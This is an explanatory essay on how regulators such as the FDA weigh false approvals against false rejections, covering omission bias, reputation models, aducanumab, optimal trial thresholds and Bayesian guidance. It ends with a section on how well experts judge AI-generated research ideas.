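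*FDA Serves Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a statistical study that found the FDA slowed its approvals after a major product recall. Fear of blame would produce that pattern, since a recall reminds officials that a false approval can hurt them. But a recall can also alert reviewers to a danger they had overlooked, so some of the slowdown may be sensible.

### Omission bias and identifiable victims

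Psychologists have found that many people judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. They then asked what was the highest death rate from the vaccine that people would accept.

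Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. But *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people set a limit well below 9. Those people accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed six children for every ten it saved.

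Some variations on the experiment resemble drug approval more closely. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, people were even less willing to vaccinate when only children in a susceptible group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. Many drugs have side effects like this. In later work, Ritov and Baron found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when they expected to learn the outcome of the decision. The bias shrank sharply when people heard that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. Drug reviewers can rarely assume this, because the patients a drug harms are usually not the ones it saves.

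Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine, but readers of such a magazine may have had unusually strong views about it.

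Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also questioned the vaccine experiments, disputing that parents' reluctance shows a bias against acting. In their reply, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss evidence that people sometimes prefer action, or prefer whatever is normal. The finding about moral blame is better supported. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful 2020 replication of a 1991 experiment. The replication's 313 participants rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction.

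These experiments tested students and parents, not regulators. An FDA reviewer who turns down a drug also has to write a letter saying so. The results are therefore better evidence about how the public will judge the FDA than about how its reviewers think.

Omission bias would matter less if officials got equal credit for approvals that went well. Baron and Ritov found a hint that they might. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who had reached the same result, one by switching shares and one by keeping them. When the result was the worse of the two possible ones, 68% thought the investor who kept the shares would feel less bad. When it was the better one, a small majority thought the investor who switched would feel happier, though that difference could have been chance. The best-known honour at the FDA is the medal President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey for keeping thalidomide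 off the market. According to a commentary quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, her colleagues concluded that saving lives by acting quickly earned no credit.

The blame for a false approval also depends on who the victims are. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. According to a former FDA employee writing in the magazine Asterisk, the deaths at first received limited coverage because most of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after a government report described the death of a young white girl, who was no more identifiable than the men, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

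Experiments on identifiable victims have given mixed results. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl as to a cause described with statistics. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference. A named victim may matter to the FDA mainly because reporters and members of Congress can tell that person's story.

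### An agency that guards its reputation

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, thinks blame for bad drugs is only one of the agency's worries. In *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA, he argues that its power rests largely on its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy. Officials have to maintain that reputation with Congress, scientists, companies and patients, who want different things.

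Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turned this into a mathematical model. As a review goes on, the agency sees evidence of harm build up:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random variation. The longer the agency watches, the better it can tell danger from bad luck. If it approves a dangerous drug, it can't easily repair the damage to its reputation, because recalling the drug amounts to admitting the mistake. It therefore waits to approve until the expected benefits outweigh both the expected harms and the value of what it could still learn.

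In this model the agency delays even if it has no special dislike of risk. A reviewer who cared only about patients would also wait for some extra information, since a recall can't revive people who have already died. So delay alone doesn't prove that the FDA is protecting itself.

Delay can also damage the agency's reputation if the people waiting can complain. The model predicts quicker approval for diseases with organised patients. It also predicts quicker approval for the first drug for a disease, because the pressure falls once patients have something to take. Companies the FDA knows well should also get quicker approval, even some with slightly worse safety records than average, because officials are less uncertain about them.

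The data fit these predictions fairly well. Carpenter (2002) found that reviews were shorter when a disease received more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. Which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no difference. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It attributes up to 70% of large companies' advantage in approval times to the FDA's familiarity with them and to their being early with a drug for a disease.

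The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that the FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as average. Both divisions deal with diseases whose patients are well organised. But there is also good reason to decide faster on drugs for fatal diseases, so the comparison can't show how much of the speed came from pressure from patients.

Patients with rare and little-known diseases are at the other extreme. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Econlib, describes babies with short bowel syndrome, who must be fed through a vein. In the 1990s, researchers recommended adding fish oil to the fluid, but the FDA did not approve a version containing it until 2018. Alexander blames the incentives, not the staff, and says few people hear about such cases because each disease affects only a few hundred patients. One Econlib reader doubted that a large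 randomised trial would show any benefit from the fish oil. If that reader is right, this was not a false rejection.

### AIDS activists and the cost of delay

AIDS activists in the 1980s could say publicly that they expected to die before the FDA decided on drugs that might save them. Journalists could interview them, unlike most victims of false rejection.

According to Asterisk's summary of Carpenter's account, AIDS and cancer patients changed the FDA much more than complaints about the drug lag had. The patients accused the agency of letting them die, rather than just of being slow. The FDA gave patients with no alternative access to experimental drugs, and began to accept fewer trials and quicker measures of success for some diseases.

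Activism sped up the FDA's approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, but Carpenter and colleagues report that fundraising and political pressure then declined considerably. Activism did less to speed up the approval of later AIDS drugs. These were arguably better, but until 1992 the FDA took longer to approve them than it had taken with AZT.

Davis, in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, criticises the case for faster approval because it treats quicker access as all that patients need. Patients also need to know whether a drug works, and they may never find out if the FDA approves it too early.

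### Pressure to approve

Officials who fear complaints may also become too lenient. The economist Clare Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. In the 1980s a formal review was often likely to lower a company's prices. The company would protest, but customers rarely noticed when they missed out on a price cut. Leaver expected commissioners with shorter terms to worry more about complaints and so to hold fewer reviews.

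The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* reports that the share of companies facing a review fell from 64% in 1982 to about 5% in 1990 in states that shortened commissioners' terms, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. The larger fall where terms were shortened fits Leaver's theory, but new commissioners may also have held fewer reviews because they were still learning the job.

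Drug companies complain about delays at the FDA, and their fees pay for much of the review. Deadlines add to the pressure. As one approaches, investors and patient groups begin to weigh in, Carpenter told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008). According to Asterisk, patient groups have become more professional since the 1980s, partly with money from drug companies. Jacobin's *How Big Pharma Turned FDA Approval Into a Rubber Stamp* (2025) argues that the industry uses its wealth to influence patients, doctors and the FDA, and that this has made drugs less safe and effective.

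Direct evidence that lobbying helps companies win approvals is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues included companies' lobbying budgets in their 2004 analysis and found no consistent sign that political influence shortened reviews. But most of their data came from before the industry's fees became as important as they are now, and they measured how quickly the FDA approved drugs, not whether it approved bad ones.

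Once a drug is on sale, regulators can be blamed for withdrawing it. This can make a false approval hard to correct, although Tabarrok, writing for FEE, claimed that continued testing corrects such errors. In 2008, for example, the FDA granted the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. The follow-up study did not convince the agency that the drug worked for that disease. When officials moved to withdraw the approval, the manufacturer fought them, and patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive protested at a public hearing.

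The FDA won, but one official called the episode "Armageddon" in an interview for Herder (2023), *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Patients who might lose a drug are as easy to interview as patients injured by one. Herder cites a review of the first 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancers and blood disorders, which found that only 5 of 93 approved uses had been withdrawn.

### Aducanumab

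Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known recent case in which the FDA seems to have approved a drug too readily. It removes amyloid plaque from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials of the drug in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Biogen later argued that a fuller analysis showed a benefit in one of them.

The FDA then worked with Biogen to examine the data. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from two House committees, reports at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in a year. FDA staff and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing for the agency's outside advisers, although the FDA's statisticians had doubts about the evidence. None of the 11 advisers recommended approval.

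In April 2021 an internal FDA council also took an unfavourable view of ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, an option officials had never asked the advisers about. It granted this on 7 June because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients.

Patients and the company both wanted the drug approved. The Alzheimer's Association (2021) called the decision "a victory for people living with Alzheimer's and their families". Biogen had forecast peak sales of up to $18 billion a year. According to RAPS, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency based its decision on the data but also listened to patients' needs. An internal FDA review found that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate, though more extensive than usual. This record can't show whether the company, the patients or officials'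 own hopes for the drug mattered most.

The blame came quickly, mostly from experts. Three advisers resigned, some large hospitals refused to use the drug, and Medicare agreed to pay only for patients in approved studies. Sales in 2021 were $3 million. Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025).

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease that the FDA approved in 2016 against its advisers' vote. In *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (Conversations with Tyler, 2021), Carpenter notes that many insurers refused to cover it because they did not know whether it worked. An approval that experts don't trust may give patients little access.

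Aducanumab may still have done some good. Lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people, with results published in 2022. But the FDA did not have those results in 2021, and its advisers had good reason to think the evidence for aducanumab was too weak.

The health department's inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies problems with three, all of which the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Investigators chose 10 of the 24 because people had already raised doubts about them, so three in 24 probably overstates how common such cases are. The investigators found no malfeasance or systemic failure, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

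### What the incentive argument proves

Blame makes reviewers too strict if they care about it and are blamed more for a death from a false approval than for a death from a false rejection. In the earlier formula, this second condition means that k is greater than 1. That is probably true of most drugs, because the people who would benefit don't know about them. But when patients are organised and a company expects billions in sales, k may fall below 1, and reviewers would then approve too many drugs. For example, if B and H are equal and k is 0.5, a reviewer would approve a drug with only a 34% chance of being good.

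Even when we know whether reviewers reject or approve too much, we don't know how large the error is. Nobody has measured k, and the harm also depends on how many drugs fall between the right threshold and the one reviewers use. Suppose the right threshold is 50% and fear of blame raises it to 91%. If 5 of every 100 applications fall in that range, the FDA wrongly rejects at most 5, and some of those drugs would have been bad anyway. If 40 do, the loss could be eight times as large.

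Individual cases can't show whether an agency usually rejects or approves too much. Carpenter agrees that the FDA was plausibly too slow to allow COVID-19 tests, but points out that critics can always find a case in which an agency was too cautious. The approval of aducanumab is equally weak evidence that the FDA usually approves too much.

Review times also suggest that blame is only part of the explanation. Reviews became much faster after 1992. Officials could still expect a scandal over a dangerous drug, as Vioxx showed, but they now had more staff and a deadline to meet.

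## How should the two kinds of error be weighed?

Fear of blame can push a reviewer's threshold above or below the right one. The right threshold depends on how much good the proposal would do if it is good, how much harm it would do if it is bad, and how likely it is to be good.

### The threshold rule

The earlier rule for minimising deaths was to approve when p, the probability that the proposal is good, exceeds H / (H + B). The rule also works when the benefit B and the harm H include pain, disability or money, if both are measured in the same unit. If rejection counts as zero, approval is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. If B is 10 and H is 20, the threshold is 20/30, or two thirds. At p = 0.7, approval is worth 7 − 6 = +1. At p = 0.6, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the reviewer should refuse.

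The threshold for approval depends only on the ratio of H to B. The possibility of saving thousands of lives doesn't settle whether to approve a drug, because a drug given to that many people could also do a lot of harm. If H is 1 and B is 10, as they might be for a mild drug against a fatal disease, the threshold falls to 9%.

A trial result alone doesn't determine p, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested work. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, a drug that passed a single trial had a 90% chance of working if 200 of the 1,000 worked, but only a 60% chance if 40 did. With a threshold of two thirds, a reviewer should approve the drugs that passed in the first case and refuse those that passed in the second, even though both groups met the same statistical standard.

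### When it pays to wait

A reviewer can also ask for another test. Take the proposal with p = 0.7, B = 10 and H = 20, for which immediate approval is worth +1. A perfect test would let the reviewer approve it only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The test adds 6, so it is worth running if the delay and other drawbacks of testing subtract less than 6.

Suppose a proposal has a 70% chance of being good, and that approving a good one gains 10 while approving a bad one loses 20. Approving it without a test is worth 1 on average. A test that passes 90% of good proposals and 2.5% of bad ones raises this to 6.3 − 0.15 = 6.15, so it is worth using if testing causes losses of less than 5.15. Any test becomes less useful as the reviewer becomes more certain. When the chance that the proposal is good is 95%, even a perfect test adds only 1, and a delay that lost a tenth of the benefit would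 cancel nearly all of that.

When rejecting a good drug would forgo a large benefit, the regulator should sometimes demand more evidence, although critics of slow approval usually assume it should demand less. Suppose the probability p that a proposal is good is 0.5, and the harm H from approving a bad one is 20. If the benefit B from approving a good one is 10, the reviewer should refuse the proposal as it stands, and a perfect test is worth 5. If B is 18, immediate approval is still a mistake, since it is worth 9 − 10 = −1, but the test is now worth 9. The larger benefit makes it more important to find out whether the proposal is good. Immediate approval becomes better than refusal only when B passes 20, and even then a cheap, quick test may be better still.

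### Harm that comes late or rarely

So far, we have assumed that approving a bad proposal causes all of H, but the reviewer can often withdraw approval later. Suppose that the benefit of 10 and the harm of 20 each build up evenly over ten years, and that a study will show after one year whether the product is good, even if it is not on sale. Approving immediately and withdrawing if necessary is worth 7 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Waiting for the study is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. The option to withdraw makes immediate approval slightly better, because a mistake causes only one year of harm.

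That depends on withdrawing a bad drug promptly. If withdrawal took five years, immediate approval would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and waiting would be clearly better. Makena stayed on the market for twelve years before it was withdrawn. If the first year of sales were enough to do all the harm, as with a product that can't be recalled or a poison that acts decades later, approval would be worth only 1. But delay can do permanent harm too, so irreversibility is a reason for caution only when a larger share of the harm from approving than of the benefit lost by waiting is permanent.

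Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, point out that people often learn about a drug's risks only once it is on sale. They think the FDA weighs errors of commission far too heavily relative to errors of omission. Their first point can support early approval, if sales produce knowledge that trials can't, but it can also support caution, because some of that knowledge comes from injuries.

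Trials are especially poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a fatal reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could die. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients.

In principle, the rule accounts for a rare disaster by adding its probability times its size to the expected harm. Suppose a product is certain to work and brings a benefit of 10, but might cause a disaster of size 10,000. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, it subtracts 1 and the reviewer should approve. If the chance is 1 in 500, it subtracts 20 and the reviewer should refuse. But no ordinary trial could tell those two probabilities apart if the disaster would strike everyone at once, as a reactor accident or a new epidemic might.

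A good record is also little reassurance. Gains and losses tend to average out over hundreds of approvals if each mistake is small, but one very large mistake can outweigh all the rest, as Vioxx may have done under PDUFA. Reviewers therefore have good reason to look for ways a product could do far more harm than its trials suggest. But they need some evidence that such a disaster is plausible, because someone can imagine one for almost any product, and refusing a product may leave people exposed to a disaster it would have prevented.

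### A threshold for each disease

The numbers in these examples are invented. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated real numbers for 25 of the diseases that cause the most early death in the United States.

They imagined a trial in which n patients take a new drug and another n take a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average results by its standard error to get a score, Z. On average, Z is about 0 for a useless drug and about δ√I for one that works, where δ is the size of the drug's effect and I = n/(2σ²) measures the information in the trial (σ is the standard deviation of patients' results). The FDA approves the drug if Z is above a critical value, λ, usually 1.96, which a useless drug exceeds 2.5% of the time.

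Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a working one fails. N patients have the disease. Approving a useless drug costs each of them c₁ in side effects, and rejecting a working one costs each of them c₂. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave the drug a 50% chance of working, so the expected loss is proportional to

Nc₁α + Nc₂β + nc₁ + nγNc₂

The first two terms are the losses from wrong decisions, the third is the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial, and the fourth is the harm from delay. Each extra patient per group makes everyone wait longer for a working drug, and Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ so that this extra wait does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting the drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group therefore does 4% as much harm as rejecting it.

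For a trial of a given size, raising λ slightly stops some useless drugs and also some working ones. The best λ is where the two effects balance:

c₁φ(λ) = c₂φ(λ − δ√I)

Here φ is the height of the normal bell curve. Solving for λ gives

λ = δ√I/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/(δ√I)

The first term is halfway between the typical scores of a useless drug and a working one. The second raises the approval threshold if side effects are worse than the disease and lowers it if the disease is worse.

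For c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo used a national study of the burden of disease to rate each illness from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer came out at 0.71. The same method applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug. They assumed that a working drug improves the average result by an eighth of a standard deviation. The best trial for pancreatic cancer then has 1,027 patients per group, so δ√I is 2.83 and

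λ = 1.42 + ln(0.07/0.71)/2.83 ≈ 0.60

Their own threshold, calculated from unrounded costs, is 0.587. A useless drug would exceed it 27.9% of the time, eleven times the usual rate.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
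| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The threshold rule explains why the figure for pancreatic cancer is so high. With H = 0.07 and B = 0.71, the reviewer should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working. A useless drug is about ten times as likely as a working one to score just over 0.59, so a drug with that score has done badly. Montazerhodjat and Lo would still approve it, because they count a missed treatment as ten times worse than the side effects of a useless one.

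In this analysis, the best threshold is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five. FEE published Tabarrok's article on the analysis under the claim that the FDA is "far too conservative", which reflects only part of the result. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is also larger than a conventional one, which would need 1,345 patients per group to detect the same effect 90% of the time. When many people would benefit from a drug, it is worth testing it for longer to avoid rejecting it by mistake.

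In a 2017 revision with the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2019 version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, they point out that other decisions also affect the balance between the two errors, including which patients to study, how long to follow them and what to measure.

Weighing the errors against each other is a much older idea. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) traces it to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, starting with Savage's work in the early 1960s, and derives the same formula for the critical value. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find which weights would justify the usual standard. If a trial passes 2.5% of useless drugs and 90% of working ones, and half of all drugs work, the standard is right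 when a false approval is about three times as bad as a false rejection. If only a quarter of drugs work, it is right when the two errors are about equally bad. A regulator who uses the usual standard may therefore be unusually worried about approving bad drugs, or may just think that most drugs don't work.

### Testing the assumptions

Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 50% chance that a drug works because this matches the ethical principle that experts should be uncertain before they randomise patients. That principle doesn't require exactly even odds, and the result is very sensitive to the odds chosen. When they raised the chance to 60%, the share of useless pancreatic cancer drugs that would pass rose from 27.9% to 51.2%.

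They didn't try a much lower chance that a drug works, but their formula shows what would happen. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer, 100 of them work, and each trial has 1,027 patients per group. In the table, each useless drug that passes counts as a loss of 0.07 and each working drug that fails as a loss of 0.71.

| Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Total loss |
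|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 81 | 23 | 15.2 |
| 8.5% (best if 10% of drugs work) | 93 | 76 | 10.5 |
| 27.9% (best if 50% of drugs work) | 99 | 251 | 18.4 |

The best standard is still looser than the usual one, but the usual one is now better than the 27.9% standard. If the researchers could also choose the trial size, the best design would have about 1,670 patients per group and pass only about 4% of useless drugs. A regulator who adopted the 27.9% standard without knowing how often such drugs work could easily do more harm than good.

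Montazerhodjat and Lo probably also overvalue a working drug. Their model counts the harm to each patient from rejecting it as the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure. A drug that improves results by an eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely to cure the disease. If it relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c₂ would be 0.071, about the same as c₁, and the tolerated error for a trial of the same size would fall to about 8%.

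The severity scores are also averages over everyone with the disease. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05 because most of the 3.7 million men who have it are not about to die of it. A man whose cancer has spread is much more likely to die of it, so 1.2% would be much too strict for a drug meant for him.

The model also allows only two kinds of drug, one with no effect and one with a fixed effect. In a trial with 1,027 patients per group, a drug twice as effective as Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed would pass the usual standard more than 99.9% of the time, so a looser standard would save almost nobody. A drug half as effective as they assumed would pass only 29% of the time under the usual standard and 80% under the looser one. So the gain from loosening the standard comes mostly from drugs with modest effects, whose side effects matter more to the decision. Grieve extends the method to a range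 of possible effects, which would let a regulator take this into account.

Using 0.07 for the side effects of every drug hides such differences. If a harsh chemotherapy drug's side effects were rated 0.2, the tolerated error for pancreatic cancer would fall to about 17% in a trial of the same size. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest estimating each drug's side effects from earlier trials, which would be a clear improvement. Their analysis also counts only health, so it omits the money that patients and insurers spend on a useless drug.

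The remaining assumption is that the standard doesn't affect which drugs companies test. Tabarrok argues in the FEE article that the analysis therefore understates the harm of strictness, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all. That is a fair criticism, but a looser standard can also attract bad drugs. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $500 million. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, so a company testing one can expect to earn $12.5 million, and the trial isn't worth running. If the chance of passing rises to 27.9%, the company can expect about $140 million. If it could run three trials and submit only the best, it would have a 62% chance of at least one passing. As more companies did this, the share of drugs that work would fall, and the best standard would become stricter again.

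The comparison with the FDA is also imperfect. When the agency required two successful trials, a useless drug had only about a 0.06% chance of passing both, so the real standard for many common diseases was far stricter than 2.5%. For serious diseases it was often looser. The FDA can accept a higher risk that a drug will fail when patients have few other treatments, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication. The agency already varies its standard with the disease, as Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, but by judgment rather than a published formula.

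### Asking patients

Patients may rate the severity of an illness or side effect differently from the national average. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices. The devices differed in how long they extended life, how well patients could function, and how often they caused complications or death. The choices showed how much of one outcome patients would give up to improve another.

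The researchers then considered a device that, if it worked, would give patients one more year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it worked, it would raise the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by 10 points. By the patients' valuations, getting a useless device was 3.5 times as bad as missing a working one. For a trial with 600 patients per group and a 50% chance that the device worked, the best limit on the chance of accepting a useless device was 3.2%, and a working device would pass 83.2% of the time.

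That is close to the usual 2.5% and far below the 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. Under the threshold rule, these patients would want at least a 78% chance that the device worked. They were fairly demanding because the device had serious risks even if it worked, which made its net benefit small.

| Change to the device | Best tolerated error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| No added risk of death | 4.5% |
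| Added risk of death of 1 point | 2.0% |
| Added risk of complications of 5 points | 7.7% |
| Added risk of complications of 12.5 points | 1.3% |

Patients also differed in how much risk they would accept. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best error rate to tolerate was 9.4%. Risk-averse patients would not have wanted the device even if it worked, so for them no trial result could have justified approving it.

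No single threshold suits both cautious patients and those who would accept more risk. Cautious patients can still refuse the device if the FDA approves it, but patients who would accept the risk can't have it if the FDA rejects it. This favours a looser standard when patients understand the evidence. The argument is less persuasive when the evidence is wrong, because patients who believe that a useless device works can't make an informed choice about it.

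The survey is a better guide to the weights than a general measure of disease, but it can't provide the probability that a device works. Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed 50%, as Montazerhodjat and Lo had. If the probability were 10%, the same valuations would give a tolerated error of about 0.4%. Heart-device makers and the FDA helped pay for the study and employed several of its authors. The companies would gain from looser standards, but a result of 3.2% doesn't seem slanted in their favor.

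Somebody also has to decide whose answers count. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose an advisory board of patients, caregivers, doctors, companies and regulators. The board would suggest weights, and the FDA would make the final decision. Patients should have a large say because they bear most of the consequences of both errors. The board would also need its other members to represent people left out of a survey of current patients, such as those who pay for the treatment.

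### The FDA's Bayesian guidance

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance to drug companies, would allow decisions of this kind. The FDA's user-fee agreement with the industry had committed it to publishing such a draft. In Bayesian statistics, researchers start with a "prior", which describes what they know about a drug before the trial, and update it with the trial's results. This gives a probability that the drug works, which is the p in the threshold rule.

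The draft describes three ways to decide whether a trial has succeeded. A company can set the threshold so that an ineffective drug passes at most 2.5% of the time, as in an ordinary trial. It can agree with the FDA on how probable a worthwhile benefit must be, for example 98%. Or it can choose the threshold that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, as Montazerhodjat and Lo do.

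Most of the draft's examples use earlier evidence, especially for children and rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from coming back, won approval in 2022 after its maker combined the main trial with data from an earlier one. The draft also allows "skeptical" priors, for instance when several similar drugs have failed. These would help with the problem of the 10% chance, although the FDA notes that they have not been standard practice.

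The choice of prior can decide the outcome. Suppose a trial's result is ten times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. A reviewer who gave the drug a 10% chance of working before the trial should now give it 53%, while one who gave it 50% should now give it 91%. If approval requires at least a two-thirds chance that the drug works, the first reviewer would reject it and the second would approve it.

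In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026), the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft. The FDA no longer insists on the usual limit on false approvals when the prior contains real information, which they called a major break with the past. But they worried that companies would choose optimistic priors, so they asked that every company state its prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. Frank Harrell, in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), also welcomed the FDA's first proposal to judge trials by purely Bayesian measures.

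Scott Evans and three other statisticians were more critical, arguing, according to Eglovitch, that wider use of these methods could compromise the safeguards that make trial results reliable and replicable. They have a point about priors. Under the usual standard, the chance that a useless drug passes is the same whatever anyone believed beforehand, so a company can't improve its odds by making optimistic assumptions. But that standard doesn't measure how likely an approved drug is to work, and the FDA has to form some view about that anyway. A stated prior at least lets critics see what that view was.

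The draft has only one paragraph on weighing the two errors. In a blog post, Witold Więcek praised the draft for including it but doubted that anyone could confidently design a trial from it. The draft doesn't propose weights for any disease or explain who should choose them.

In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, Viele (2026) expects the calculation to be easy but agreeing on priors and weights to be hard. Two companies with similar drugs might get different terms because they dealt with different reviewers, and a company might lose its agreed terms if a reviewer left. A trial of the diabetes drug Trulicity provides some precedent for agreeing on weights, since it used a formula that combined the drug's effectiveness, safety and patients' weight loss. The industry group BIO has asked the FDA to say when it will still expect companies to meet the usual limit on false approvals,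 according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance*.

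## What is lost when good AI-generated plans are blocked or delayed?

Even with a sensible threshold for approval, reviewers can miss good AI-generated plans. They may misjudge a plan, mark it down because an AI wrote it, or have too many plans to read. Nobody has measured how often reviewers wrongly reject AI-generated plans in general. That would require putting a random sample of rejected plans into practice and counting how many worked. Researchers have instead studied narrower questions, mostly how experts treat research ideas, forecasts and diagnoses that come from a machine.

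### Research ideas before and after the work

The best experiment on how accurately experts judge AI-written plans found that they overrated them, contrary to what critics of cautious review might expect. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for research on language models, 24 written by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas without knowing which were which. The experimenters then assigned the ideas at random to researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts scored the finished work, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

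| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The overall score of the AI ideas fell by about two points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The finished AI projects also scored below the human ones on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, this gap could be due to chance.

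Reviewers went wrong partly because they assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once there were results, reviewers noticed when a method barely beat a simple alternative or used too much computing power. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

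These errors are false approvals, but they can lead to false rejections when money is short. A funder who backed ideas with an overall score of at least 5 would have paid for the average AI idea and turned down the average human idea, which did at least as well in the end.

On most measures, an idea's score on paper was also only weakly correlated with its score in the second round. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to excite them less than the others afterwards. A low score on paper was therefore weak evidence that an idea was bad, and a strict reviewer would probably have rejected some of the better ideas along with the worse ones. We can't tell how many from this experiment, because nobody had to accept or reject anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

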